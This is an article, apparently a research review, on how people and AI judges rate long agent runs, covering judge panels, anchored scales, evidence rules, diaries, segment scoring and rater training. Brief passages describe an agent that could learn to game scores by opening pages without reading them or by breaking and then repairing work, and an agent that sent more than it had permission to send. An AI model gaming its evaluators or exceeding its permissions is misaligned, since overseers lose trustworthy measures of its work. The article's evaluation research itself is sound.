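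The three leading models come from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. The three were still the most accurate panel, since a panel of three judges with low error rates can be more accurate than a panel of eleven with more varied errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

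*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Polling one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of .94 to .97 within panels of copies of the same Qwen3 model.

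An AI judge can also share mistakes with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. If this carries over to agent runs, training an agent with a similar model as judge would leave the mistakes the two models share uncorrected and might reinforce them.

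People may be useful on such a panel even if they are less accurate than the AI judges, provided that they make different mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only .07. Researchers could measure the correlation between human and AI judges' errors by having both rate long runs that have trusted reference scores. A low correlation would justify paying for human ratings. But the correlation could also be high, since a clear closing report could lead both to overrate the same runs.

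## Anchored scales, checklists and evidence rules

Adding raters doesn't remove an error that they all make, but a better form might. If the only question on a form is "How careful was the agent, from 1 to 5?", raters have to decide for themselves what counts as careful, which parts of the run matter and what separates a 3 from a 4. Appraisal researchers spent decades trying to settle these questions in the wording of the form, and people who evaluate agents now use similar methods.

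### Building a scale from incidents

A behaviourally anchored rating scale illustrates its points with concrete examples of behaviour. Smith and Kendall introduced this kind of scale in 1963, for rating nurses. In outline, their method has four steps:

1. People who know the job agree on the qualities that matter, then write down incidents that show good, average or poor work on each.
2. Other people get the incidents in mixed order and sort them back into the qualities. The researchers drop any incident that people sort in different ways.
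3. Judges score each remaining incident for how good or poor the work was. The researchers drop incidents on which the scores vary widely.
4. Each surviving incident goes on the scale at its average score.

Smith and Kendall called the sorting step "retranslation" because it resembles translating a text back into its original language to check whether the meaning was preserved.

In the following invented example, 20 annotators sort and score three incidents written for the quality "checks facts before acting on them". The developer keeps an incident only if at least 15 annotators sort it under that quality and the standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, is no more than 1.

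| Incident | Sorted as intended | Average score (standard deviation) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the hotel's page and finds that the price is per night before entering it in the budget | 18 of 20 | 4.8 (0.4) | Keep |
| Compares hotels on three websites | 11 of 20 | Not scored | Drop |
| Asks the user to confirm the price | 17 of 20 | 3.5 (1.5) | Drop |

Half the annotators gave the last incident a 5 because the agent didn't guess, and half gave it a 2 because it could have looked up the price. Dropping the incident keeps the scale clear, but the developer still has to decide what agents should do in that situation.

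With a behavioural observation scale, raters instead record how often someone did something, for example from "almost never" to "almost always". A supervisor has to estimate this from memory, but a rater with an agent's log can count. An agent can score high on frequency and still have missed the one check that mattered, so frequency questions are better for describing an agent's habits than for finding the cause of a particular failure.

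### The verdict on rating formats

In 1980, Landy and Farr published a review of research on performance rating. Landy later recalled that it covered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, Landy and Farr found no clear evidence that any one rating format was better than the others. They called for a moratorium on research into formats.

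However, much of this research judged formats by rater errors. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), for example, compared anchored scales, the same scales without their anchors, and a third format by how prone each was to rater biases. Since measures of rater error are poor indicators of accuracy, some formats could have improved accuracy without anyone noticing. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues make this argument in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (2012) and cite several studies that used better measures and found benefits.

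Anchored scales have their own problems. Hoffman and colleagues note that raters can find it hard to match very specific anchors to what they saw, and that two anchors at different points on the scale may both fit. For example, an agent might look up one price and guess the next. Raters may also treat an anchor as a requirement when it was only meant as an example.

### Definitions and examples on the form

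To avoid these problems, Hoffman and colleagues tested frame-of-reference scales. These define each quality and give examples of effective and ineffective behaviour, but don't tie the examples to particular scores.

In Hoffman and colleagues' field study, supervisors and subordinates rated 321 managers on seven qualities. They used an ordinary form for the first 131 managers and the new form for the other 190 in later years. With the new form, the qualities accounted for 31% of the variance in ratings, up from 19%, and error accounted for 40%, down from 50%. The researchers didn't assign the forms at random, and they revised other parts of the form at the same time, so the definitions and examples may not explain all of the improvement.

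The average correlation between qualities also fell, from .58 on the ordinary form to .40 on the new one, but this is poor evidence that the new form reduced halo (the influence of general impressions). These averages were calculated without minus signs, and 10 of the 21 correlations on the ordinary form were negative. With the signs included, the average of the published correlations rises from .28 to .36.

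The laboratory study is more convincing. Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to three groups, who watched two videotaped meetings and rated the manager in each on five qualities. Two of the groups used forms with definitions and a checklist of behaviour, and differed only in whether their form also included the examples. The table shows how far these two groups' ratings were from reference scores that three trained assessors had agreed on, for each of Cronbach's four parts of accuracy. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

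| Part of accuracy | With examples | Without examples | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation (overall level) | 0.63 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Differential elevation (which manager was better) | 0.31 | 0.36 | No |
| Stereotype accuracy (which qualities were stronger overall) | 0.28 | 0.31 | No |
| Differential accuracy (who was strong on what) | 0.20 | 0.24 | Yes |

Hoffman and colleagues also analysed these measures together with a fifth, the correlation between a student's ratings and the reference scores. In that analysis, the examples accounted for about 18% of the variation in accuracy. The third group, which trained with the ordinary form, showed an effect of almost the same size (19%).

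If this carries over to agents, examples should help a developer decide what to repair, which depends on differential accuracy. They may help less with choosing the better of two runs. The students also watched everything they rated, whereas a rater may skip steps in a long trajectory. Examples on a form can help with a skipped step only by giving the rater a reason to look for it.

### The order of the questions

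The layout of a form may also affect halo. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* (Kim, 2020) analysed the scores that 11 newly trained raters gave 30 English essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Raters saw one criterion at a time and couldn't go back. Each rater scored the essays in three separate sessions, one with the criteria in the usual order, one in reverse order and one in random order.

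Raters separated the criteria most clearly when the order was random, with an index of 6.44, compared with 4.68 for the usual order and 4.36 for the reverse. But the correlations between criteria hardly changed, averaging .74, .76 and .79 respectively, and two raters showed signs of halo in every session. Kim suggests that both fixed orders encouraged halo by putting similar criteria, such as content and organisation, next to each other.

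Leaving time between criteria may help more. Kim also had four experienced teachers score the essays on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. The correlations between their scores on different criteria averaged only about .39, though the teachers' experience could explain much of the difference.

On a form for agent runs, a developer could separate similar questions, such as "efficient" and "avoids unnecessary actions", and shuffle the rest, except any that raters must answer before seeing the result.

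### A scale for checking facts

An anchored scale for agents should describe things a rater can point to in the log. A hypothetical scale for "checks facts before acting on them" might use this definition: "Before taking a step that depends on a fact, the agent looks for evidence that could show the fact is wrong. Ignore whether the fact turned out to be right and how tidy the agent's notes are."

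| Score | What the log shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent consults a source that could contradict the fact, and acts on what it finds | Opens the hotel's page, sees that $317 is the price per night and budgets $634 for two nights |
| 4 | The agent does this for the most important facts and marks the others as unchecked | Budgets $634 and notes that it hasn't checked for local taxes |
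| 3 | The agent consults no such source, but marks the fact as an assumption and does nothing irreversible | Enters $317 as "assumed total for two nights" and books nothing |
| 2 | The agent checks the fact only against its own notes or another agent's | Adds up the budget again from notes that already contain the wrong total |
| 1 | The agent acts without any check, or ignores evidence against the fact | Books the room as $317 for two nights after the page has shown a nightly price |

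The agents in the Florida trip would get a 2 for the lodging price. They reviewed the budget more than once, but each review repeated the original misreading. On a vague "carefulness" scale, those reviews might have raised their score. Raters must also ignore how the fact turned out, so an agent that guesses the right price should still get a 1 if it books without checking.

These anchors are only a first draft, and a developer should put them through the sorting and scoring steps before using them. The form also has to specify which facts to rate, because a long run contains many. If raters score a run by its worst check, an agent that checks each fact properly 95% of the time has a 77% chance of a clean record with five facts, but only 36% with twenty. If they average over all the facts instead, one disastrous omission barely changes the score. It is better to rate a few important actions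 separately and report both the average and the lowest score.

### What people use to evaluate agents now

*EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of agents, uses an anchored scale from 0 to 2. Raters must judge what the agent did, not what it said it intended, and write a short note on the evidence for each rating. If the evidence is insufficient, they record their uncertainty rather than infer good conduct from a successful result.

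The anchors are illustrative, and the lowest one covers too much. An agent can get a 0 for taking an unauthorised action, concealing a limitation or leaving no usable evidence. The last of these also fits poorly with the instruction to record uncertainty. If people had sorted and scored these cases separately, as Smith and Kendall proposed, the cases would probably not all have received the same score.

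In *HALO* (the name is unrelated to halo error), Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 annotators judge 8,000 responses from agents that offer help without being asked. Annotators recorded what the agent did on four levels: it only looked things up, drew the user's attention to something, prepared something, or acted with outside effects. These levels describe behaviour and don't rank its quality. In one case, the agent had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and an annotator accepted it. Another model added a name, a place and a request, and was marked as doing too much, although both had acted at the highest level.

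A later part of the form builds in a kind of halo effect. Annotators first decided whether a response was acceptable overall, and if they accepted it, the system automatically recorded its timing and extent as appropriate. This happened for 4,425 responses, so the data can't show whether annotators would have criticised the timing of a response they had accepted. Asking about timing and extent before the overall verdict would avoid this.

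#### Requirement lists

A requirement list divides a judgement into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the total under $1,200?" and "Does it include both nights of lodging?" In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues used programs to check three to seven groups of requirements per task. In one policy-review task, 64 of 70 runs got the main rulings right, yet 21 omitted an exception that applied. A human rater satisfied with the rulings could easily overlook the missing exception, but a separate list item for it gives the rater a reason to check.

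#### Rules for blame and evidence

The definition of a root-cause step also works as a rule for raters. Qi and colleagues told annotators to choose the earliest uncorrected mistake that contributed to the failure. This could reduce recency and salience errors, because raters can't choose a late or dramatic mistake if an earlier one also qualifies.

In their pilot, Qi and colleagues required annotators to cite specific evidence for every error and told them not to fill in missing steps from their own knowledge of the task. The second rule discourages speculation, but raters who apply it strictly could leave out real faults. The search result in the Florida trip didn't show that the prices were per night, so a rater who knew this from experience might have had nothing in the log to cite.

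In the pilot, a step also counted as an error only if all three annotators marked it. If each annotator independently has an 80% chance of noticing a real error, all three will notice it only 51% of the time, while at least two will notice it 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity makes false alarms rare but misses many real errors.

*AgentHabit* (2026) gives an AI judge similar instructions, which human raters could also use. Each question comes with a decision procedure, and the judge has to cite the part of the record that settled the answer. If two labels are close, the judge has to name the one it rejected and explain why the chosen label fits better. It can't use "not applicable" to avoid a hard case.

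The table shows which errors each device could reduce. The routes are inferred from how the errors arise.

| Device | Error it could reduce | How |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each quality | Halo from confusing similar qualities | Raters know what belongs under each question |
| Anchors | Severity and leniency | Raters give each score the same meaning |
| Requirement list | Salience error and halo | Raters have to consider quiet requirements as well as conspicuous ones |
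| Earliest-cause rule | Recency and salience errors | Raters have to rule out earlier faults before choosing a late or dramatic one |
| Cited evidence | Halo and misplaced trust in the agent's report | Raters have to return to the log |

### What rubrics do to agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree well when the written scoring criteria in a rubric are narrow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), annotators checked individual requirements in research reports and in coding runs of up to 180 turns. They agreed on 90.4% of the requirements, with a kappa of .81. Their instructions included a useful evidence rule: a plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it. The annotation took about 500 person-hours.

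For *ClawTrack* (2026), three experienced professionals scored 50 turns on four qualities of the agent's process and agreed with a kappa of .87. An AI judge agreed with them slightly less on how well the agent had verified its results than on the other qualities, apparently because people can disagree about how much checking is enough. Anchors like those in the fact-checking scale are meant to define how much is enough.

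Agreement can also be poor with a rubric. Two annotators for *TraceDance* (2026) agreed on 81% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but kappa was .31 because they passed only one response in six. In *FinTrace* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between people on the quality of final answers was .57. Broader questions may be one reason for the lower figures, but the tasks and raters also differed. These results don't show how much the rubrics helped, because no group did the same work without one.

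*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares good and bad rubrics on AI outputs shorter than agentic trajectories. It uses pairs of responses in which the worse one is often longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task before seeing the responses. The criteria included requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

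Two annotators then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the better response 92% of the time with the human-written criteria, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by an AI model, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The annotators didn't judge the pairs without criteria, so the result doesn't show whether the AI-written criteria were worse than none. It does suggest that a rubric that omits what matters can lead people to the wrong answer, which is a risk for developers who have a model draft it.

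### How a form can mislead raters

Anchors and checklists usually describe failures that someone has already seen. The training materials for human evaluators on the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects, similarly highlight common AI failures. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) notes that evaluation is fairly quick at present because the errors are often glaring. As agents improve, the remaining errors may look quite different. An evaluator who has learned to look for corrupted files could miss a plausible design that doesn't meet the client's needs.

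An open question helps raters report faults that the anchors don't cover. Pei and colleagues' form let annotators flag problems other than timing and extent, and annotators did so for 1,000 of the 3,575 rejected responses. Most of these flags concerned unsupported evidence or irrelevant actions. A developer can review these answers regularly and turn recurring problems into new anchors.

Raters may also match the wording of an anchor without considering its purpose. If the top anchor says only "opens the source", an agent could earn a 5 by opening a page and ignoring it. An agent trained on these scores might learn to open pages without using them. The fact-checking scale is meant to prevent this by requiring the agent to act on what it finds, but a rater still has to read the page to know whether it did. Listing requirements doesn't guarantee that raters will do this checking either. In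 the controlled experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people accepted just as many wrong answers when the interface listed the requirements.

Clear rules can make raters agree on the wrong answer. If a rule defined the root cause as the first error message in the log, raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would often blame a crash that the agent had already fixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a less extreme case with AI judges of news summaries. Clarifying the rubric raised agreement among the judges, but their agreement with expert human ratings changed by only −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

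Raters can also agree on a score but disagree about the reasons for it, and comparing only overall scores would miss this. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people and an AI judge scored agents' behaviour in 50 scenarios and marked which listed behaviours they had seen. The judge's scores correlated with the average human scores at .84, but the judge marked only 63% of the desirable behaviours that most people had marked.

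Agreement between people and AI judges can also depend on which form each uses. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared forms that ask for one overall score with forms that ask about separate qualities. In one of three comparisons, rank correlations between people and AI judges were at least .54 when only the people scored separate qualities, and at most .40 when only the judges did. In the other two, which group scored separate qualities made almost no difference. A developer who wants to know whether an AI judge can replace people should therefore give both the same form.

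Researchers could test anchors on agent runs by adapting Hoffman and colleagues' laboratory study. All raters would get the same runs, questions and definitions, but only half would get the anchors. The runs should include some faults that the anchors describe and some that they don't. If the anchors improve accuracy only on the faults they describe, raters may be treating them as a list of things to find. If accuracy falls on the other faults, the anchors are drawing attention away from new failures, even if raters agree with each other more.

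## Diaries, running notes and rating in segments

By the time raters fill in even a good form, they may have forgotten or skipped much of what happened. Appraisal researchers therefore also tried to change what raters do while they watch. For example, a supervisor who keeps a performance diary notes specific behaviour soon after it occurs and consults the notes when writing the appraisal. Someone rating an agent already has a full log, so keeping a diary needs a justification other than preserving the facts.

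### Storing facts or organising them

A supervisor who remembers only a judgement such as "she's reliable" can check it against dated notes of what the employee did. Such notes should also protect ratings of early work from being distorted by later performance. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, later lectures changed delayed ratings of an earlier one.

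A diary may also help by organising memory. A supervisor usually sees several people doing several jobs in no particular order, and has to regroup all this by person before rating anyone. The experiments in DeNisi's book measured this grouping with a clustering score. The researchers asked people to recall what they had seen, and counted how often one recalled event was followed by another about the same person. The score is

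(R − E) / (M − E)

where R is that count, E is the count expected by chance and M is the highest count possible. It has the same form as kappa, with 1 for perfect grouping and 0 for chance. Suppose a supervisor recalls three events about Ann and three about Ben. Here E is 2 and M is 4. Recalling all of Ann's events and then all of Ben's gives a count of 4 and a score of 1, while strict alternation gives a count of 0 and a score of −1.

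### Diaries in the laboratory and at work

In 1989, DeNisi, Robbins and Cafferty assigned 63 raters to four diary-keeping conditions and showed them videotaped incidents of people at work. Raters who arranged their diaries by person were more accurate in both recall and ratings. This suggests that how raters arrange their notes matters, not just whether they keep them. But with only about 16 raters per condition, a difference between two conditions is uncertain by about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction, so the experiment provides little information about the size of the benefit.

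DeNisi and Peters then tested the idea in workplaces, in two field experiments published in 1996. One tested structured diaries, and the other tested structured recall, in which supervisors who have kept no diary go through what they remember in an organised way before they rate. DeNisi and Peters reported that both aids improved recall, lowered ratings overall and helped supervisors distinguish between employees.

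Neither experiment could show that the ratings became more accurate, because nobody had reference scores for the employees, which DeNisi calls the criterion problem. The outcomes listed in DeNisi's book are recall, elevation (here, how high the ratings were), discriminability (how well they separated people or qualities) and the supervisors' reactions. Elevation and discriminability are closely related to leniency and range restriction, and DeNisi warns against assuming that fewer rating errors mean greater accuracy.

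These measures could improve while accuracy falls. Suppose three employees deserve 5, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and their supervisor gives all of them a 6. After keeping a diary, the supervisor gives them 3, 5 and 7. The average is lower and the ratings separate the employees more, but the mean squared error rises from 0.67 to 1.67.

### Reasons for doubt

Raters choose what to write in a diary, and that choice can be biased. Balzer (1986), in *Biases in the recording of performance-related information*, found that first impressions influenced what people recorded. A rater who liked the opening of an agent's run might note mainly its good steps. Those notes would be specific and accurate but unrepresentative, and the rater could later mistake them for good evidence that the run deserves a high score.

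Diaries also failed to prevent contrast effects between one person's work and another's. *Diaries, Checklists, Evaluations, and Contrast Effects in Measurement of Behavior* (Maurer, 1993) reports two studies that found these effects in both diaries and checklists of behaviour. In one study, diaries may even have strengthened the contrast effect on later ratings. Checklists did better than diaries but didn't eliminate the effect. Similarly, when people read one agent run after another, their notes on a mediocre run may depend on whether the previous run was excellent.

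In another experiment, raters who kept diaries gave higher ratings, the opposite of what happened in the field. In *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels*, Cisneros (1996) randomly assigned 72 students on a college course to three groups. One group kept a daily diary with one good and one bad example of the professor's teaching, another rated the teaching every week, and a control group rated only the textbook until the end of the course. The diary group gave the professor the highest final ratings and the control group the lowest, with reliable differences on six of nine measures.

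Because the professor had a reputation as an excellent teacher, Cisneros thought the diaries had made the ratings more accurate. The diaries could equally have made students more lenient. Including a poor teacher would have helped show which explanation was right, since diary keepers should rate a poor teacher lower than the control group does if diaries improve accuracy.

It is also unclear whether taking notes improves ratings in job interviews. Fischer and Breaugh found in *An Investigation of Interviewer Note Taking in the Field* that interviewers who took more notes, and more detailed ones, gave applicants higher ratings. Among applicants who were hired, the ratings also predicted later job performance. But interviewers may simply write more about applicants who impress them.

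The problem that diaries address may also be smaller than it seems, because a delay before rating doesn't always make ratings less accurate. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy of immediate and delayed performance ratings* (Murphy, Philbin and Adams, 1989), 182 people watched videotaped lectures, either to rate the lecturer or to learn the material. They rated the lecturer immediately or after one, three or seven days. Delay affected accuracy, but after long delays the people who had watched to learn gave more accurate ratings than those who had watched only to rate. This may be because the two groups differed in whether they formed a judgement while watching or later from memory. In the experiment in *Systematic distortions in memory-based behavior ratings*, ratings made the next day were more accurate than immediate ones.

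### What notes add to a complete log

Even with a complete log, the rater has to pick out the steps that matter, connect related steps, and avoid letting an early opinion determine the rest of the rating.

Notes written in the order of the log do little for any of these, because they are just a shorter log. The 1989 experiment suggests arranging notes by whatever the rater has to judge. For most agent runs, this would be a requirement or a fact that later steps depend on, rather than a person. In the Florida trip, a page headed "lodging price" would have grouped the search result at step 72, the entry at step 73, the approvals and the later recheck. The rater could then have seen that every check relied on the same unverified reading.

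Telling raters to "note anything important" isn't enough to stop them from recording evidence selectively. An older method has raters record only incidents of especially good or poor work. According to the National Research Council, one of the main objections to it among measurement experts is that it omits important behaviour. A rater who used it on an agent's log would record a crash but miss an assumption the agent never stated. Keeping a separate page of notes for each requirement gives the rater a reason to look for evidence on all of them, and an empty page shows where they have recorded none.

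Raters can write such notes themselves, read an AI-written summary, or score the run in parts and let a fixed rule combine the scores. The benefits and risks in the table are mostly inferred.

| Form | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's own notes, by requirement | Related steps appear together | A first impression influences what the rater writes down |
| AI-written summary without a verdict | The rater finds the relevant parts of a long log sooner | The rater misses whatever the summary omits |
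| Segment scores combined by a rule | No part of the run gets extra weight because of its position | The rater misses faults that cross segments |

#### AI-written summaries

A summary can mislead raters without giving a verdict. For example, a summary of the Florida trip might read "The lodging agent found five places to stay, including one at $317 for two nights." This states the agent's mistake as fact. The summary could instead read "The lodging agent recorded $317 as the total for two nights (step 74). The search result lists a price of $317 (step 72)." This is longer, but it leaves open whether $317 covers both nights. A summary for raters should attribute the agent's claims to the agent and link each one to the evidence.

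No study appears to have compared raters who see an AI summary of an agent run with raters who don't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest, but they compared three handmade summaries with one another and also gave everyone the full record. Zhang and colleagues gave their student raters factual summaries without root-cause judgements, and had no comparison group without summaries.

The evidence from AI judges is modest. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method for finding root-cause steps on 200 runs. In the full method, a model summarises each segment of the log, outlines the run and uses both to choose original steps for closer study. It found the exact root-cause step in 28% of the runs, compared with 22% when they replaced this material with the same number of excerpts from evenly spaced positions and hid where the excerpts came from.

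The difference was 12 runs, which wasn't statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. Part of it came from a rise in unusable answers, from 3% to 8.5%. The summaries helped more with showing the model the root-cause step than with getting the model to choose it. People might have the same difficulty, since even with a good guide to the log they would still have to work out which of several suspicious steps caused the failure.

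### A 120-step run in five segments

An invented run helps explain segment scoring. An online shop asks an agent to calculate its quarterly sales by region and email a report to the sales manager. The totals must be in euros and count every order once. The agent takes 120 steps.

The developer cuts the log into segments where the agent finishes one subgoal and starts another, so the segments differ in length. It is better to make the cuts before rating begins, so that raters can't place them to suit an opinion they have already formed.

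**Scoring each segment.** The rater reads the segments in order. For each one, the rater scores the agent's conduct from 1 to 5, cites the steps that justify the score and lists any faults the agent hasn't yet repaired.

| Segment | Steps | Conduct | Evidence | Open fault at the end of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the request and plans | 1–16 | 5 | Step 12: plan covers every requirement, with conversion to euros during cleaning | None |
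| Cleans the sales data | 17–44 | 2 | Step 31: deletes 40 real orders as duplicates without comparing order numbers | 40 orders missing |
| Calculates the totals | 45–80 | 4 | Step 58: finds that the count is 40 short and restores the orders | None |
| Writes the report | 81–106 | 4 | Step 97: copies the totals correctly | None |
| Sends the report | 107–120 | 4 | Step 112: looks up the manager's address in the staff directory | None |

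The developer combines the scores using a rule fixed in advance. They report the average and the lowest conduct score, and fail the run if any open fault breaks a requirement. So far the average is 3.8, the lowest score is 2 and the run passes.

The order of the segments does not affect this average. But in the belief-adjustment model, a rater who starts at 3 and moves halfway towards each new score would end at 3.9 for these segments in this order, and at 3.0 if the segment with the 2 came last.

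**Checking between segments.** The run shouldn't have passed. At step 12 the agent planned to convert the amounts into euros during cleaning, but at step 44 it marked the cleaning as complete without converting them. The calculation then used the "amount" column as if it were in euros. Each segment looks reasonable by itself, because the plan is good, the cleaned file contains valid dollar amounts, and the arithmetic is correct.

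To catch this, the rater checks everything passed from one segment to another, such as files, figures and assumptions, and compares what the agent produced in the earlier segment with how it interpreted it in the later one. Here, the sales file was in dollars, but the agent later treated it as being in euros. The rater adds an open fault, with step 44 as the root-cause step, and lowers the conduct score for cleaning to 1. The average falls only to 3.6, which would still count as a decent run under a rule that used the average alone, but the run now fails because the totals are in the wrong currency.

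#### Handling the repair

The deletion at step 31 and the repair at step 58 fall in different segments. The rater keeps the low conduct score for the cleaning segment, because the agent still took a careless risk, but doesn't count the fault against the result, because it was later repaired.

The rater shouldn't add points for the repair either. If the rater had raised the third segment's score from 4 to 5 for restoring the orders, the original average would have been 4.0 instead of 3.8. An agent trained on such scores could gain by breaking things in one segment and fixing them in the next.

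Raters should keep a fault marked as open in their notes until they can cite the step that repaired it. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked for errors in the work of real agents. In three trials with a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the original error. The agent had carried on after its mistake, and they said they had expected it to correct itself later.

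### What segments cost

Writing scores and citations adds to the rating time. If a rater needs 15 seconds for each of 120 steps, one reading takes 30 minutes. Scoring five segments at two minutes each, plus five minutes of checking in total, would bring this to 45 minutes. The extra 15 minutes is half the time a second rater would need for one reading. Segment scoring is meant to reduce errors that raters share, while a second rater is meant to reduce errors they don't share, so the better use of time depends on which kind of error is larger.

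The more serious drawback of segments is that raters lose context. Hu and colleagues found that the median error in their runs became apparent 17 steps after the root-cause step. If a developer cut a log every 24 steps regardless of content, two steps that far apart would fall in different segments about 71% of the time. Cutting at subgoals should make such splits less common, because related steps then tend to stay together, but it can't eliminate them. The failures in *LongRCA Bench* are even harder to keep within one segment, since a median of 48 steps followed the root-cause step.

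Smaller segments make each score easier to justify, but they create more pairs of scores to check for conflicts. Five segments give 10 pairs, and twelve give 66.

Results from AI judges also suggest that judging a run piece by piece does not by itself improve accuracy. Using the same model, Zhang and colleagues found the exact root-cause step in 7.6% of 1,140 runs when the judge read the whole log at once, and in 5.3% when it went through the log step by step. Their own method, which combines segment summaries with original steps and the instructions that agents passed to one another, found it in 24.1%. The methods differ in other ways, but the ranking fits the idea that a judge working piece by piece needs a way to connect distant steps.

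Segment scores don't remove every effect of order. Contest judges who score each performance immediately still favour later performers, and a rater impressed by the planning segment may score the cleaning segment more generously. A developer could give each segment to a different rater, but then nobody would know the whole run unless another person did the checking between segments.

One rater could instead score the same segment of every run before moving on to the next segment. In 1956, Johnson and Vidulich proposed a similar arrangement, in which raters judge everyone on one quality at a time. DeNisi recounts that they thought it could reduce halo, but that a 1963 reanalysis found no significant difference.

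Raters who score as they go can also commit to a judgement they should change. The deletion at step 31 looks worse before step 58 than after it, and raters can't see the missing conversion until they compare segments. Raters should therefore be free to revise a score at the end, with a reason, while the developer keeps the original. If most revisions raise scores on successful runs and lower them on failed ones, hindsight is probably affecting the conduct scores.

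### Checking while the agent is still working

Users can also check an agent's work in parts while the agent is running. Zhou and colleagues built a model that determines when an agent should pause for confirmation. It compares the time a check takes with the time lost if an error is discovered late, when the user has to find it and the agent has to redo every step from the error onwards.

One of their tasks, editing images, had 12 steps of about 10 seconds each, and the model assumed that the agent gets each step right 91% of the time. At that rate, it would complete all 12 correctly 32% of the time. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. With a check after step 6, it has to redo five, which saves a minute. If the mistake comes at step 12, the early check only adds time.

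In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played the cooking game, in runs of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task once with checks chosen by the model and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

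These averages come from pairs of runs that both contained an error in the same place. In a run without errors, the extra checks would have saved nothing. The benefit should therefore shrink as agents become more reliable, unless the model reduces the number of checks, as it is designed to do.

The experiment measured time and preference, so it provides much weaker evidence about rating error. 81% of participants thought the checks reduced errors, but Zhou and colleagues didn't compare how accurately people judged the work under the two arrangements. The model also assumes that every step before a confirmed one is correct. If a user approves a faulty step, any later search for the error starts after that step and can't find the cause. Segment scoring carries the same risk if raters don't reconsider a segment once they have scored it.

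Zhou and colleagues suggest that grouping steps into larger chunks could make errors much faster to find, because a user could check the chunks first and then look inside the faulty one. In the ideal case, a user could find the first error among 120 steps in seven checks by halving the remaining stretch each time. Halving works only if the user can tell at each point whether something has already gone wrong. A user who has forgotten what the agent promised at step 12 will see nothing wrong with a cleaned sales file in dollars at step 44. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI model search logs by repeated halving, it found the exact root-cause step in 3.4% of runs, fewer than when it read the whole log at once.

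## Training raters to share one standard

Even with notes and better forms, raters must still decide what counts as good work, and two people may judge the same step by different standards. Appraisal researchers have tried to eliminate these differences through training since at least the 1940s. Early courses warned raters about common errors. Later courses instead taught raters a shared standard, which made their ratings more accurate, at least in the laboratory.

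### Warning raters about errors

Error-avoidance courses define halo, leniency and similar errors, show how they appear in a set of scores, and tell raters not to make them. These courses do change scores. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes a three-day workshop from 1975 that reduced rating errors, apparently for six months.

By 1981 only three published studies of these courses had checked whether the ratings also became more accurate, and none found an improvement. In one, by Bernardin and Pence (1980), people who had taken the course gave less accurate ratings than people with no training. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the course had taught raters to produce a certain pattern, with lower averages and bigger differences between qualities.

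Suppose an agent deserves a 6 for both its result and its restraint, and an untrained rater gives it those scores. A rater who has just learned that similar scores are a sign of halo might lower one of them to 4. The usual measure of halo improves, but the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2.

Warning raters about common errors can also make accuracy training less effective. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested 108 raters and found that error training reduced halo without improving accuracy. Raters who took both error training and accuracy training were less accurate than those who took accuracy training alone. By analogy, warning raters that people overweight late events may lead some of them to discount late faults that did ruin the result.

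### Frame-of-reference training

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed teaching raters what good and bad work looks like, so that they all judge by the same standard. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, used a 45-minute version for students who were about to rate videotaped managers:

1. Define the qualities. The trainer reads out definitions of five qualities, such as analysis and sensitivity, and explains the points on the scale.
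2. Show examples at each level. The trainer explains, for instance, why one piece of behaviour would earn a 2 for leadership and another a 4. Trainees also practise matching behaviour to qualities.
3. Practise. Trainees watch and rate a manager who does some things well and others badly.
4. Compare with expert scores. The trainer writes everyone's ratings on a board, then reveals what the experts gave.
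5. Discuss the gaps. The trainer points to the behaviour that justifies each expert score.

Bernardin and Buckley meant the training mainly for raters whose standards differed from their organisation's. Stamoulis tested whether these raters benefit more than others and found no difference in how much their accuracy improved. For raters in general, the training improved three of Cronbach's four parts of accuracy, all except elevation (the overall level of the scores). A developer therefore has little reason to reserve it for raters whose standards seem different.

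### How much accuracy improves

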